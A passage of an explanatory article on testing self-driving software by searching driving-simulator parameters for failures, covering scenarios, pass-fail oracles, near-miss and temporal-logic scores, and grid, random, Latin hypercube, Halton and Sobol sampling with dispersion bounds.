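# Searching Simulation Parameters for Failures of Autonomous Vehicles

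## What is a parameter search in a driving simulator?

A parameter search tests self-driving software in a driving simulator by varying the simulator's settings to find combinations that make the software fail. These settings, or parameters, can include the density of the fog, the number of lanes or the speed at which a pedestrian walks. Testers pick a value for each one, let the software drive through the resulting scene, note whether anything went wrong, and repeat with other values, often hundreds or thousands of times. Ideally, they find the failures before a real car meets the same conditions.

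Waiting for those conditions on the road takes too long. Waymo has more road experience than almost anyone, but it still uses simulation for events such as a vehicle suddenly cutting across three freeway lanes (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). Testers also can't produce a foggy evening on demand, and, as Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues (2019) point out in *Paracosm*, they can't ethically run over a pedestrian to demonstrate a fault. Paracosm is a programming framework for simulated driving tests. One of the tests built with it, in which a pedestrian steps out in front of the car, is a simple example that illustrates most of the ideas in this field.

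### The software and the closed loop

The system under test is the self-driving software, or the part of it that testers want to examine. The ego vehicle is the simulated car it drives. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual software as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) supply raw data. Perception turns the data into a list of things such as lanes, traffic lights and a person at the kerb. Planning predicts where the moving things will go, then works out a path and speed for the car. Control converts that plan into steering and braking commands.

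When a car hits a pedestrian who steps into the road, the collision looks much the same whichever of these modules failed. Perception may have missed her, prediction may have wrongly forecast that she would stop at the kerb, the planner may have braked too gently, or the controller may have followed a good plan badly.

In other systems, called end-to-end, one learned model takes in sensor data and outputs a driving plan or the commands themselves. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that many current end-to-end systems still build internal maps and lists of objects, and that they count as end-to-end because their training is aimed at the final driving behaviour. Waymo uses a few large models and adds a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. A parameter search can treat all these designs alike,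 because the simulator only needs to supply sensor data and read the commands.

The cheapest way to test such software is to show it recorded drives and compare its plans with what the human driver did. In this open-loop testing, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines it, the model's actions do not affect future states. Even if the software would have braked half a second late for a pedestrian, the next recorded frame shows the road as the human driver saw it. In closed-loop testing, braking late leaves the car nearer to the pedestrian, and the next image shows her larger and further into the lane. *LaWanle* (2026) describes closed-loop tests in scenes that researchers reconstruct from real drives, where the simulator renders every view from the state that the model's driving has produced.

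The difference matters because errors accumulate. Open-loop tests judge the software in situations that an expert driver got into, as Guan and colleagues put it, while closed-loop tests judge it in situations that its own driving led to. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares a benchmark that scores four-second plans with one that lets the software drive for minutes. It suggests, but does not prove, that there is a "snowball effect" in which deviations too small to matter in the first benchmark grow into failures in the second. Even so, a search for collisions practically needs closed-loop tests, because whether the car hits a pedestrian depends on what it did in the seconds before.

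A simulator runs the loop in small time steps. In the example code in *Foundations*, the introductory documentation for the driving simulator CARLA, one step lasts 0.05 seconds, so a 15-second test takes 300 steps. At each step, the rendering engine draws the view from the car's camera, including the effects of light and fog. The system under test receives this image and outputs steering and throttle commands. A physics engine then calculates how the car would move, given its mass and the road surface, while the other cars and pedestrians follow their own scripts. The rendering engine uses the new positions to draw the next image.

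By default, the CARLA simulator runs as fast as it can, without waiting for the driving software to finish its computations. Testers therefore usually switch to a synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for a signal before each step. This makes runs more predictable, but it also gives slow software as much time as it needs.

### Scenarios, ranges and the design domain

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) introduced the vocabulary that most of this literature uses, which distinguishes three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses the road in front of the car". A logical scenario turns the words into parameters with allowed ranges. A concrete scenario has one value for every parameter, and a simulator can run only scenarios at this level. To become a test case,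 a concrete scenario also needs criteria for passing and failing. Later schemes, such as the one in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026), add a fourth, "abstract" level.

In the logical scenario of Majumdar and colleagues, a pedestrian waits beside a straight road and starts to cross when the car comes within a certain distance, the trigger distance. The two parameters are her walking speed, from 2 to 10 metres per second, and the trigger distance, from 30 to 60 metres. The parameter space is the set of all allowed pairs of values, which here forms a rectangle. Each point in it, such as a speed of 2.8 m/s with a trigger distance of 36 m, is one concrete scenario.

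The term "concrete scenario" has caused some confusion. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes scenarios that fix every road user's full trajectory from those that fix only attributes such as a speed or a distance. A parameter search uses the second kind, because the ego vehicle's path is the result of the test and cannot be fixed in advance.

A little arithmetic shows why the two parameters need testing together. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the car holds 15 m/s and never brakes, and that the pedestrian starts 5 metres from the edge of the car's path, which is 2 metres wide. Walking at *w* metres per second, she is in the path from 5/*w* to 7/*w* seconds after she sets off. The front of the car arrives after *d*/15 seconds, where *d* is the trigger distance. It hits her if

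75 ≤ *d* × *w* ≤ 105.

If the pedestrian crosses at 2 m/s, every trigger distance from 37.5 to 52.5 m ends in a collision. At 30 m the car passes before she reaches its path, and at 60 m she is already across. Above 3.5 m/s she escapes at any distance in the range. The collisions fill a curved strip that covers about 5 per cent of the rectangle of speeds and distances, so predicting a collision requires both values. Real driving software can brake, swerve or fail to notice her, which changes the shape of the strip in ways that no formula gives, so the collisions have to be found by running the simulator.

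The same scene can take more parameters. Paracosm exposes fog, lighting and the road layout as well, and with them the example looks like this:

| Parameter | Type | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | continuous | 2 to 10 m/s |
| Trigger distance | continuous | 30 to 60 m |
| Fog density | continuous | 0 (none) to 1 (very dense) |
| Light intensity | continuous | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Number of lanes | discrete | 2, 4 or 6 |

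A continuous parameter can take any value in an interval, so there is always another value between any two that the testers have tried. A discrete parameter takes its value from a finite list. Some lists, such as lane counts, have a natural order, but others, such as car colours, do not. Without an order, a search cannot choose a value close to the last one it tried.

The parameter ranges should follow from the operational design domain, the conditions in which a driving system has to work. A domain can be as narrow as one highway near Stockholm in sunny weather, an example from *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021). Many researchers list what belongs in a domain using six layers from the German research project PEGASUS: the road, traffic infrastructure, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, the environment, and communication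 including digital maps. In the earlier example, the lane count belongs to the first layer, the pedestrian to the fourth, and fog and light to the fifth. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines these layers with 21 driving behaviours to produce families of scenarios. It also adjusts the pass criteria to the conditions, for instance by requiring a longer time to collision when visibility is poor.

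If dense fog lies outside the domain, the question after a crash in dense fog becomes whether the system should have noticed that it had left its domain. In practice the domain's border is unclear, since Zhang and colleagues know of no method that defines a domain completely. They also point out that the parameters of a logical scenario never capture everything in its verbal description. For example, a pedestrian who hesitates halfway or turns back still fits the words "a pedestrian crosses", but the table above has no parameter for either behavior, so a search over those parameters cannot produce them.

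### The search loop

A search begins when the testers declare the parameters and their ranges. This choice affects how useful the results are. The neural network that Majumdar and colleagues tested had learned from drives in which pedestrians always walked at 1 m/s, so every test in the 2 to 10 m/s range lay outside its training data. Since 10 m/s is the pace of an elite sprinter, a collision at that speed shows how the software behaves but may not worry an engineer.

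Next, the testers choose parameter values, which may come from a regular grid, a random draw, or a sequence that spreads the tests more evenly than chance does. The simulator builds the scene from those values, and the system under test starts to drive. In Paracosm, the system under test runs as a separate program, and the run ends after 15 seconds or as soon as a monitor reports an event such as a collision. A rule called an oracle then determines whether the run passed or failed. The testers' program stores the parameter values with the result and usually a number, such as the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian.

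The next parameter values then come from a list if the plan is fixed, or depend on the stored results if the search is adaptive. For example, if the car missed the pedestrian by a few centimetres at a trigger distance of 36 m, an adaptive search might try 35 m and 37 m. Majumdar and colleagues ran the pedestrian test both ways, with 100 runs each time. In the adaptive version, they spread the first 85 runs over the whole parameter space and used the last 15 to try variations of the five highest-scoring runs.

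Good records let engineers reproduce and examine a failure. CARLA includes a recorder that saves the positions and speeds of cars and pedestrians, the traffic lights and the weather, and can replay the whole run exactly. Playback moves everything along its recorded path, so it cannot show whether a repair worked. To test a repair, engineers have to rerun the concrete scenario with the new software. They should also store the random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's chance events. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports that the same model's overall driving score shifts by about five points between seeds.

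### Why nobody can test everything

Continuous parameter ranges contain infinitely many concrete scenarios, so exhaustive testing can only cover a grid of chosen values. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test for a car that comes up behind a slower vehicle on a two-lane highway. The grid had 11 values each for the car's speed, the other vehicle's speed and the initial gap between them, which makes 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 runs. In 108 of these runs, the car left the road or its planner could not find a solution, and nothing went wrong in the other 1,223.

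They then added three more parameters: the car's starting position within its lane, gusts of side wind, and the grip of the road. With 11 values for each of the six, the grid would have grown to 11⁶ = 1,771,561 runs. At 15 seconds per run, with one run at a time, the first grid takes five and a half hours and the second would take 308 days. Awasthi and colleagues instead used a coarser grid, with as few as three values for one parameter, and still needed 19,800 runs. A coarser grid leaves wider gaps between the tested values, so it can miss a narrow strip of failures.

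Testing every combination of *m* values for each of *n* parameters takes *mⁿ* runs. Adding one parameter with 11 values multiplies the number of runs by 11, which more than cancels the speedup from using ten times as many machines. In the pedestrian scene, speed and distance alone need 121 runs. Adding fog, light and the three lane counts brings the total to 43,923, for one pedestrian on one straight road with no other traffic.

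The problem matters in industry, though perhaps less than the research literature suggests. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) collected 12 open questions from test engineers at a car company. One was how to handle the "infinite state space" of scenarios, which scored only 3.2 out of 5 for importance in a later vote. Another, how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete, scored 4.4. Both questions arise because untested combinations will always outnumber tested ones, so someone has to justify the choice of which to test.

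### Changing the world or changing the picture

Another line of research looks for failures by varying images instead of simulation parameters. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, though the alteration changes a neural network's output. According to Majumdar and colleagues, tools such as DeepXplore and DeepTest mostly apply two-dimensional transformations to images and check individual classifications. An advantage of these methods is that they need no simulator and can start from real photographs.

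A parameter search changes the simulated world, and the simulator renders the camera image from it. Simulated fog, for example, hides a pedestrian at 60 metres more than one at 30, whereas a uniform grey haze added to a photograph dims near and far objects equally. The simulated fog also stays consistent from frame to frame and obscures the pedestrian less as the car approaches. The run then shows whether the software slows down early or detects her too late.

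That also helps to separate harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. Zhang and colleagues note that if glare blinds the camera for a single frame, the software that tracks objects over time will very likely compensate. A test on single images counts that frame as an error, but a closed-loop test counts it only if the car drives worse as a result. When a run ends in a collision, the engineer has a description of the situation in ordinary units, such as a fog density of 0.7, a walking speed of 2.8 m/s and a trigger distance of 36 m, and can change one of these values to see whether the collision still happens.

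## How does a program recognise undesired behaviour?

At every time step, a simulator computes the exact position and speed of everything in the scene. An oracle can check a run for undesired behaviour using these numbers alone, so nobody has to watch it. Simulators log rule violations automatically. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats avoiding collisions and staying in the lane as basic requirements. Other kinds of bad driving go unnoticed unless someone has anticipated them and written an oracle for them.

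### Pass or fail

In Paracosm, the collision oracle is one line of code that checks whether the record of things the car has touched is empty. Software could pass every collision test by keeping the car still, so Majumdar and colleagues wrote a second oracle that adds up how far the car moves and fails the run if the total stays below a minimum.

*SafePlanner* (Kim, Han et al., 2026) used three oracles to test the planning software of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system. One reports collisions, one a car that stands still for too long, and one a failed mission, such as not reaching the destination in time or not completing an emergency stop. The 20,635 tests revealed 520 hazardous behaviours, which the paper sorts into 15 categories. Only 113 of the 520 fall into categories that include any collisions, so a collision oracle alone would have missed at least 407.

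Some of those 407 are cars stuck at a stop sign. Apollo stops the car by placing a virtual wall in front of it, and removes a stop sign's wall only while in stop-sign mode. In the failing runs, a lane change failed and Apollo planned a new route just after the front of the car had crossed the stop line. Apollo then classified the situation as ordinary lane following and left the wall in place, so the car never moved again.

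### Scores for near misses

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close a run came to failing, and a search that learns from earlier tests needs a number for that. The simplest is the smallest distance between the car and anything else during the run. That distance is zero in every collision, so testers can rank collisions by impact speed instead. Majumdar and colleagues tried both measures in their pedestrian test. Their near-miss score is 1 divided by the smallest distance in metres, so a miss by half a metre scores 2 and a miss by 10 centimetres scores 10. A collision scores 0, which steers the search away from failures it has already found and towards new ones around the near misses.

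To detect lane departure, a program usually starts with the car's distance from the centre of its lane. Kim and colleagues average this distance over the whole run, together with the angle between the car's heading and the lane.

Distance alone takes no account of speed. Two metres is plenty in a slow queue and almost nothing on a motorway. Time to collision, or TTC, includes both. For a car following another in the same lane, with both holding their speed,

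TTC = gap ÷ (speed of the car behind − speed of the car ahead).

If the ego vehicle drives at 15 m/s, the car ahead at 10 m/s and the gap is 20 m, the time to collision (TTC) is 20 ÷ 5 = 4 seconds. If the car behind is no faster, the two never meet and the TTC is infinite. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2021) defines TTC more generally as the shortest time until two road users touch, according to some prediction of how they will move.

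Situations with the same time to collision can require very different braking. A car closing at 5 m/s on a vehicle 20 m ahead and a car closing at 15 m/s on a vehicle 60 m ahead both have a time to collision of 4 seconds. If the vehicle ahead holds its speed, the deceleration needed to avoid a collision is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. This is about 0.6 m/s² for the first car and 1.9 m/s² for the second.

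TTC can fail altogether at intersections. Suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s is 30 m from a crossing point, and a pedestrian walking at right angles to it at 2 m/s is 5 m from the same point. The car arrives after 2 seconds and the pedestrian after 2.5. If the program treats both as points, they never coincide and the TTC is infinite. But if the car is 2 m wide and 4.5 m long, the pedestrian would walk into its side as it passed. Westhofen and colleagues describe this weakness and some remedies. The program can use the road users' full outlines, or it can compute their closest encounter, which here is about 1 m after 2 seconds. Another measure, post-encroachment time, is the interval between one road user leaving the shared area and the other entering it. Westhofen and colleagues advise combining several measures for urban intersections.

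All these quantities except post-encroachment time change during a run, so testers also have to decide how to reduce the run to one number, such as the worst value, the average, or the time spent below a threshold. Westhofen and colleagues think nobody can yet say which is best in general.

### Requirements in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Each requirement combines simple comparisons, such as "the distance is more than 1 m", with a few words that have exact meanings. "Always" means a condition holds at every moment of a stated period, as in "always stay more than 1 m away". "Eventually" means it holds at least once, as in "reach the destination within 60 seconds". "Until" means one condition holds up to the moment when another becomes true, as in "stay behind the line until the light is green".

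The language also supplies a score called robustness, which is positive if the run satisfied the requirement and negative if it violated it. For "the distance is more than 1 m", the natural score at any moment is the distance minus 1. "Always" is only as true as its worst moment, so the robustness of "always stay more than 1 m away" is the minimum over time:

robustness = minimum over *t* of (distance at time *t* − 1).

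Here are two short runs with five measurements each:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, distance (m) | 12 | 6 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3 | |
| Run A, distance − 1 | 11 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 2 | **+0.4** |
| Run B, distance (m) | 12 | 5 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2 | |
| Run B, distance − 1 | 11 | 4 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1 | **−0.4** |

Run A passes with 40 cm to spare and run B fails by 40 cm. The fourth measurement decides the score in both runs, so the engineer also knows where in the recording to look. "Eventually" takes the maximum instead of the minimum, because one good moment is enough.

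"And" becomes a minimum too, because a run that must meet two requirements is only as good as the one it meets less well. Suppose run A must also stay within 0.5 m of the lane's centre, and its largest offset is 0.3 m. The margin for that requirement is 0.2, so the combined robustness is the smaller of 0.4 and 0.2, which is 0.2. A search would now get a better score only by pushing the car further from the lane's centre, even though the near miss may matter more.

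The problem gets worse when the terms have different units. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) uses a model of an automatic gearbox with the requirement that the engine always stays below 4,000 revolutions per minute and the road speed always below 100. At 3,850 revolutions and a speed of 40, the margins are 150 and 60, so the road speed sets the minimum, even though it is 60 per cent below its limit and the engine is within 4 per cent of its own. As the margin for road speed can never exceed 100, the engine speed has no influence on the score until it passes 3,900 revolutions. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.04 and 0.6, so the engine speed determines the score. Someone still has to decide that 4 per cent of one quantity is worth 4 per cent of the other.

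The minimum also depends on only one moment of the run. A car that follows a cyclist at 1.4 m for a minute gets the same +0.4 as run A. The gearbox paper therefore replaces minimums with averages, and *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) lists further variants, each with its own trade-offs. A plain average can hide a brief violation. Kim and colleagues guide their search with a weighted sum of the average distance to the other vehicle, the average lane offset and the average heading error, using weights they tuned by experiment. The average distance is 5.0 m in run A and 4.3 m in run B, which doesn't show that only run A kept its distance.

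### Glancing failures

Runs A and B both score close to zero, on either side of the line between passing and failing. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018), in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, call failures close to this line "glancing". In their setup, a glancing failure is a collision at very low speed, while a crash at high speed scores far below zero. Whether speed affects the score depends on how the testers design it. With the requirement "always stay more than 1 m away", a car that passes a pedestrian at 1.1 m scores +0.1 whether it is crawling or doing 30 m/s.

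The test scene is a one-way street with parked cars, where a pedestrian steps out, crosses in front of the ego vehicle and then turns back. The ego vehicle had a simple controller and a camera as its only sensor, so crashes were easy to find. Runs near the boundary were much harder to find, and the search targeted the robustness closest to zero instead of the lowest.

Designers want these runs because they mark the limit of what the software can handle. In one test, the camera's neural network failed to detect a white car ahead, but the ego vehicle steered round it. The researchers then kept the colours and car models and changed only the continuous parameters (the pedestrian's speed and the starting positions of two vehicles), which resulted in a rear-end collision. By comparing the two runs, an engineer can see that the missed detection can lead to a collision, and under which conditions.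 Slightly earlier braking is also more likely to have prevented a glancing failure than a violent crash, since some violent crashes are unavoidable for any driver.

### How a collision oracle can mislead

An early experiment by Majumdar and colleagues used an oracle that was too narrow. They tested a small neural network as an adaptive cruise control, which has to follow the car in front. They had trained it on 1,034 samples recorded while driving by hand behind a red car on a two-lane road without fog. The 100 tests varied five parameters: the initial gap (8 to 40 m), the lead car's top speed (3 to 8 m/s), the fog density (0 to 1), the number of lanes (2 or 4) and the lead car's colour (black, red, yellow or blue). The oracle checked only that the car avoided a collision and moved at least 5 m in 15 seconds.

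| | Fog below 0.5 | Fog 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 51 | 49 |
| Collisions | 12 | 0 |
| Car hardly moved | 1 | 15 |
| Failure rate, collisions only | 24% | 0% |
| Failure rate, both oracles | 25% | 31% |

In dense fog the network hardly accelerated, and in 15 of the 49 runs the car covered less than 5 m. An oracle that checked only for collisions would rate the car as perfectly safe in these conditions. With both oracles, the failure rates with and without dense fog are close, and with about 50 runs in each group the remaining difference means little. A score based on the distance to the lead car would also have misled the testers. In the runs that passed, the average gap was 49.8 m in dense fog and 36.5 m otherwise, which makes the foggy runs look more careful.

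The two fog columns add up to 12 collisions, but the same runs add up to 14 when grouped by lanes, colour, initial gap or speed, so two collisions are missing from the fog columns. Both the preprint and the published version by Majumdar and colleagues have this mismatch. Even if both missing collisions happened in dense fog, the collision rate there would be only 4 per cent, and the conclusion about the oracle would still hold.

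The experiment provides no evidence about current driving systems, which learn from far more data and often use several sensors. Its second oracle is also debatable. A car that creeps at 0.4 m/s passes, since it covers 6 m in 15 seconds. Standing still in very dense fog might be the right decision if such fog lies outside the operational design domain, although the car should preferably not stop in the middle of a lane.

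### Traffic rules, comfort and blame

Some requirements are hard to write in a form that a program can check. *LawBreaker*, a tool that tests driving software against real traffic laws, grew out of dissatisfaction with oracles that check only whether the car arrives without a collision. But legislators write laws for people, so the laws can omit details a program needs. For example, *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks a language model's driving decisions against formal rules, includes the German rule on safe distance, which requires a driver to "generally" keep far enough back to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. To check this, a program needs to know how hard each vehicle can brake, and the law gives no figures.

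The result depends heavily on the assumed figures. If two cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the one behind can brake at 6 m/s², it needs 75 m to stop, ignoring reaction time. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 56 m, so the safe gap is 19 m. If it brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 45 m and the safe gap is 30 m. A car following at 25 m therefore obeys the law only under the first assumption. An inaccurate score for one condition also makes the robustness of the whole formula inaccurate, as *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) points out.

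Researchers are trying to automate the translation. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys methods that extract formal rules from legal texts, and *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) turns traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. Translation alone cannot supply the missing braking figures or determine which exceptions the word "generally" allows.

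Comfort is easier to formalise, though only roughly. In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019) wrote a braking requirement with two parts. The car must not use more than half its braking force for longer than a set time when no collision is expected, and it must not release the brakes three times in quick succession. They tested the requirement on two cars turning left across an intersection from opposite directions. The cars briefly head towards each other, which can trigger unnecessary emergency braking.

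Comfort and safety can also conflict. In one of Kim and colleagues' cases, Apollo reliably detected a stopped vehicle only at about 20 m. Full braking would have stopped the car in roughly 6.5 m, but the part of the planner that smooths the ride prevented this, and the car crashed. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) uses a score in which a smooth ride cannot make up for a crash. A run gets zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the drivable area or misses its goal. Otherwise, lane alignment counts for 50 per cent of the score, keeping to the centre for 30 and comfort for 20.

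Blame is the hardest of the three. The 2018 requirement of Tuncali and colleagues handles it crudely. It applies only while the ego vehicle is moving and measures distances from the front bumper, so a car hit from behind passes. In one set of runs on *AETHER* (2026), a testbed built on reconstructed scenes, the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements and could not react to the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle was not at fault in 200 collisions with other vehicles, and 98 per cent of these were rear-end collisions. It had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the two seconds before impact in only 6 per cent of them, so sudden braking does not explain the result. When the other vehicles could react, collisions that were not the ego vehicle's fault fell by 0.28 per run, while those that were its fault hardly changed. An oracle that counts every collision would have made the driving software appear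 much better, although only the traffic had changed.

A more principled approach compares the software with a reference driver. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) attributes a collision to the software if a "careful and competent" driver would have avoided it in the same situation. This standard comes from a United Nations regulation, but several mathematical models of such a driver exist. The paper trains other road users to provoke collisions and then judges the results by three models. The software was responsible for 88.7 per cent of the collisions under the regulation's model, 79.7 per cent under a Japanese model, and 97.1 per cent under a third, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. In 73.8 per cent of cases, the software was responsible under all three. In roundabout scenes, the figure under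 the regulation's model was only 57.5 per cent. The reference driver responds by braking, which resolves fewer conflicts when vehicles approach from the side.

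## How should tests be spread over continuous parameters?

Even with a good oracle, testers must decide where in the parameter space to run their limited number of tests. The simplest approach is to choose all the tests before running any. *ANTI-CARLA* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) calls such methods passive because they don't use earlier results. But they let testers run all the tests in parallel and repeat the same tests on every version of the software.

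Each plan below produces numbers between 0 and 1, which testers scale to each parameter's range. In the pedestrian scene, a pair (*u*, *v*) becomes a walking speed of 2 + 8*u* metres per second and a trigger distance of 30 + 30*v* metres.

### Grids, random draws and Latin hypercubes

A grid takes evenly spaced values of each parameter and tests every combination. With 100 runs, the pedestrian scene gets 10 speeds and 10 distances. The results are easy to plot, and the grid includes extreme combinations such as the slowest pedestrian at the longest distance. But the 100 runs test only 10 speeds, spaced 0.89 m/s apart. If the car hits only pedestrians moving at 3.0 to 3.7 m/s, none of the 100 runs will reveal the problem, because the nearest grid speeds are 2.89 and 3.78 m/s.

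In a uniform random plan, a program draws each value independently, with all parts of the range equally likely, so the 100 runs use 100 different speeds. The advantage over a grid grows with the number of parameters. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example from neural network tuning in which 60 runs over six settings let a grid try only about two values per setting, while random draws try 60. This helps most when only a few parameters matter, which is common in driving. *Automated Scenario Generation Using Halton Sequences* (Ferree, 2021) varied ten weather parameters in the CARLA simulator and found that the height of the sun and the density of the fog clearly affected the driving, while cloudiness and wind had almost no effect. A grid would have spent most of its runs repeating the same sun and fog values with different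 cloudiness.

The drawback of random draws is that they clump. Some tests nearly duplicate each other, while other areas stay empty.

Latin hypercube sampling spreads the tests evenly over the range of each parameter separately. For *n* tests, the program cuts every range into *n* equal slices, shuffles the slices of each parameter, and combines them so that each slice is used once. With four tests, the speed slices are 2–4, 4–6, 6–8 and 8–10 m/s, and the distance slices are 7.5 m wide. If the shuffle pairs the first speed slice with the third distance slice, the program picks a random point with a speed of 2–4 m/s and a distance of 45–52.5 m. It does the same for the other three pairs. With 100 tests, each 0.08 m/s slice of speed and each 0.3 m slice of distance contains exactly one test.

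The combinations can still be uneven. An unlucky shuffle might pair slow pedestrians with short distances and fast ones with long distances, leaving no tests of slow pedestrians at long distances or fast ones at short distances. Testers also have to fix *n* at the start, because stopping halfway leaves half of the slices empty.

### Halton and Sobol sequences

Quasi-random sequences place each new test in a gap that the earlier ones left. To get the first coordinate of a Halton point, write the number of the test in base 2, reverse the digits and put them behind the point. The second coordinate uses base 3, and each further parameter uses the next prime number. These are the first six tests for the pedestrian:

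| Test | In base 2 | Reversed | In base 3 | Reversed | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 = 1/2 | 1 | 0.1 = 1/3 | 6 | 40 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.01 = 1/4 | 2 | 0.2 = 2/3 | 4 | 50 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.11 = 3/4 | 10 | 0.01 = 1/9 | 8 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.001 = 1/8 | 11 | 0.11 = 4/9 | 3 | 43.3 |
| 5 | 101 | 0.101 = 5/8 | 12 | 0.21 = 7/9 | 7 | 53.3 |
| 6 | 110 | 0.011 = 3/8 | 20 | 0.02 = 2/9 | 5 | 36.7 |

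Reversing the digits makes the last one the most important. The last binary digit alternates between 0 and 1, so the tests alternate between the slower and faster halves of the speed range. In base 3, the last digit cycles the tests through the three thirds of the distance range. Because 2 and 3 have no common factor, any six consecutive tests cover all six combinations of speed half and distance third.

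A Sobol sequence uses base 2 for every parameter and gives each one its own list of "direction numbers", which the program derives from a polynomial. For the second parameter, the list usually starts with 1/2 and 3/4, or 0.10 and 0.11 in binary. Test 3 is 11 in binary, so it uses both numbers. The program writes 0 for each digit where they agree and 1 where they differ, which gives 0.01, or 1/4. The first three tests are (1/2, 1/2), or 6 m/s at 45 m; (1/4, 3/4), or 4 m/s at 52.5 m; and (3/4, 1/4), or 8 m/s at 37.5 m.

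Testers can stop a Halton or Sobol sequence at any point and continue it later, although Sobol points are most even when their number is a power of two. *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2017) used Halton points to choose images for testing a neural network.

### Measuring the largest gap

Dispersion is the share of the parameter space taken up by the largest box that contains no test, where a box must have sides parallel to the axes. In the pedestrian scene, speeds between 3 and 4 m/s and distances between 35 and 45 m form a box. Majumdar and colleagues measure coverage by dispersion in Paracosm because it comes with a guarantee. If the dispersion is 0.04, every box-shaped failure region that fills more than 4 per cent of the space contains at least one test.

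Few failure regions are boxes, however. In the earlier example of a car that never brakes, the collisions filled a curved strip covering about 5 per cent of the rectangle. The largest box that fits inside this strip covers only 1.05 per cent, so the guarantee requires a dispersion below 0.0105. A Halton plan finds its first collision on test 36, at 3.1 m/s and 31.5 m, after tests 16 and 24 fall just outside the strip. Random draws would need 20 tests on average to find a collision.

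Grids do badly by this measure. In a 10 × 10 grid, the strip between two neighbouring columns contains no tests and runs the full height of the rectangle, so the dispersion is 1/9, or 0.11. The 19,800-run grid of Awasthi and colleagues had only three values for one of its six parameters. If those values were the two ends and the middle of the range, the largest untested box filled half of the parameter space.

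### How fast the gaps shrink

No plan can bring the dispersion of *n* tests below 1/(*n* + 1). Parallel planes, one through each test, cut the space into at most *n* + 1 empty slices, so at least one slice has a volume of 1/(*n* + 1) or more. Dumitrescu and Jiang (2009), in *On the largest empty axis-parallel box amidst n points*, proved that the van der Corput set comes close to this limit in two dimensions, with a dispersion always below 4/*n*. In this set, which is closely related to the Halton sequence, one coordinate is evenly spaced and the other uses the reversed binary digits.

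The proof relies on the digits repeating regularly. Halving the vertical axis *q* times gives intervals of length 1/2^*q*, each of which receives one test in every 2^*q*. The tests in any one interval are therefore 2^*q*/*n* apart along the horizontal axis, so an empty box that spans the interval is at most 2^*q*/*n* wide. If this is the longest such interval the box spans, the box must be less than 4/2^*q* high, because a box at least that high would span an interval twice as long. Its area is therefore less than 4/2^*q* × 2^*q*/*n* = 4/*n*.

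For random tests, Majumdar and colleagues state a rate of (log log *n* / *n*)^½, which makes random sampling look much worse than it is. Hinrichs, Krieg and colleagues (2019), in *Expected dispersion of uniformly distributed points*, proved that with *d* parameters and *n* > *d* the expected dispersion lies between

max{ln *n* / (9*n*), *d* / (2e*n*)} and (9*d*/*n*) × ln(e*n*/*d*).

For a fixed number of parameters, the dispersion of random tests shrinks like ln *n* / *n*. The rate in the Paracosm preprint is the known rate for discrepancy, a related measure of the difference between the share of tests in a box and the box's volume. An empty box's discrepancy equals its volume, so dispersion can't exceed the largest discrepancy over all boxes. The preprint's rate is therefore a valid but very loose upper limit on dispersion. Going from 100 tests to 10,000 reduces the preprint's limit by a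 factor of 8, while ln *n* / *n* falls by a factor of 50 and the Halton rate of 1/*n* by a factor of 100. Halton's advantage over random sampling grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests.

### What more parameters do to the guarantee

The rate of 1/*n* hides a constant that depends on the number of parameters. For the Halton–Hammersley set, which extends the van der Corput set to *d* parameters, Dumitrescu and Jiang give an upper limit of

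2^(*d*−1) × (product of the first *d* − 1 primes) / *n*.

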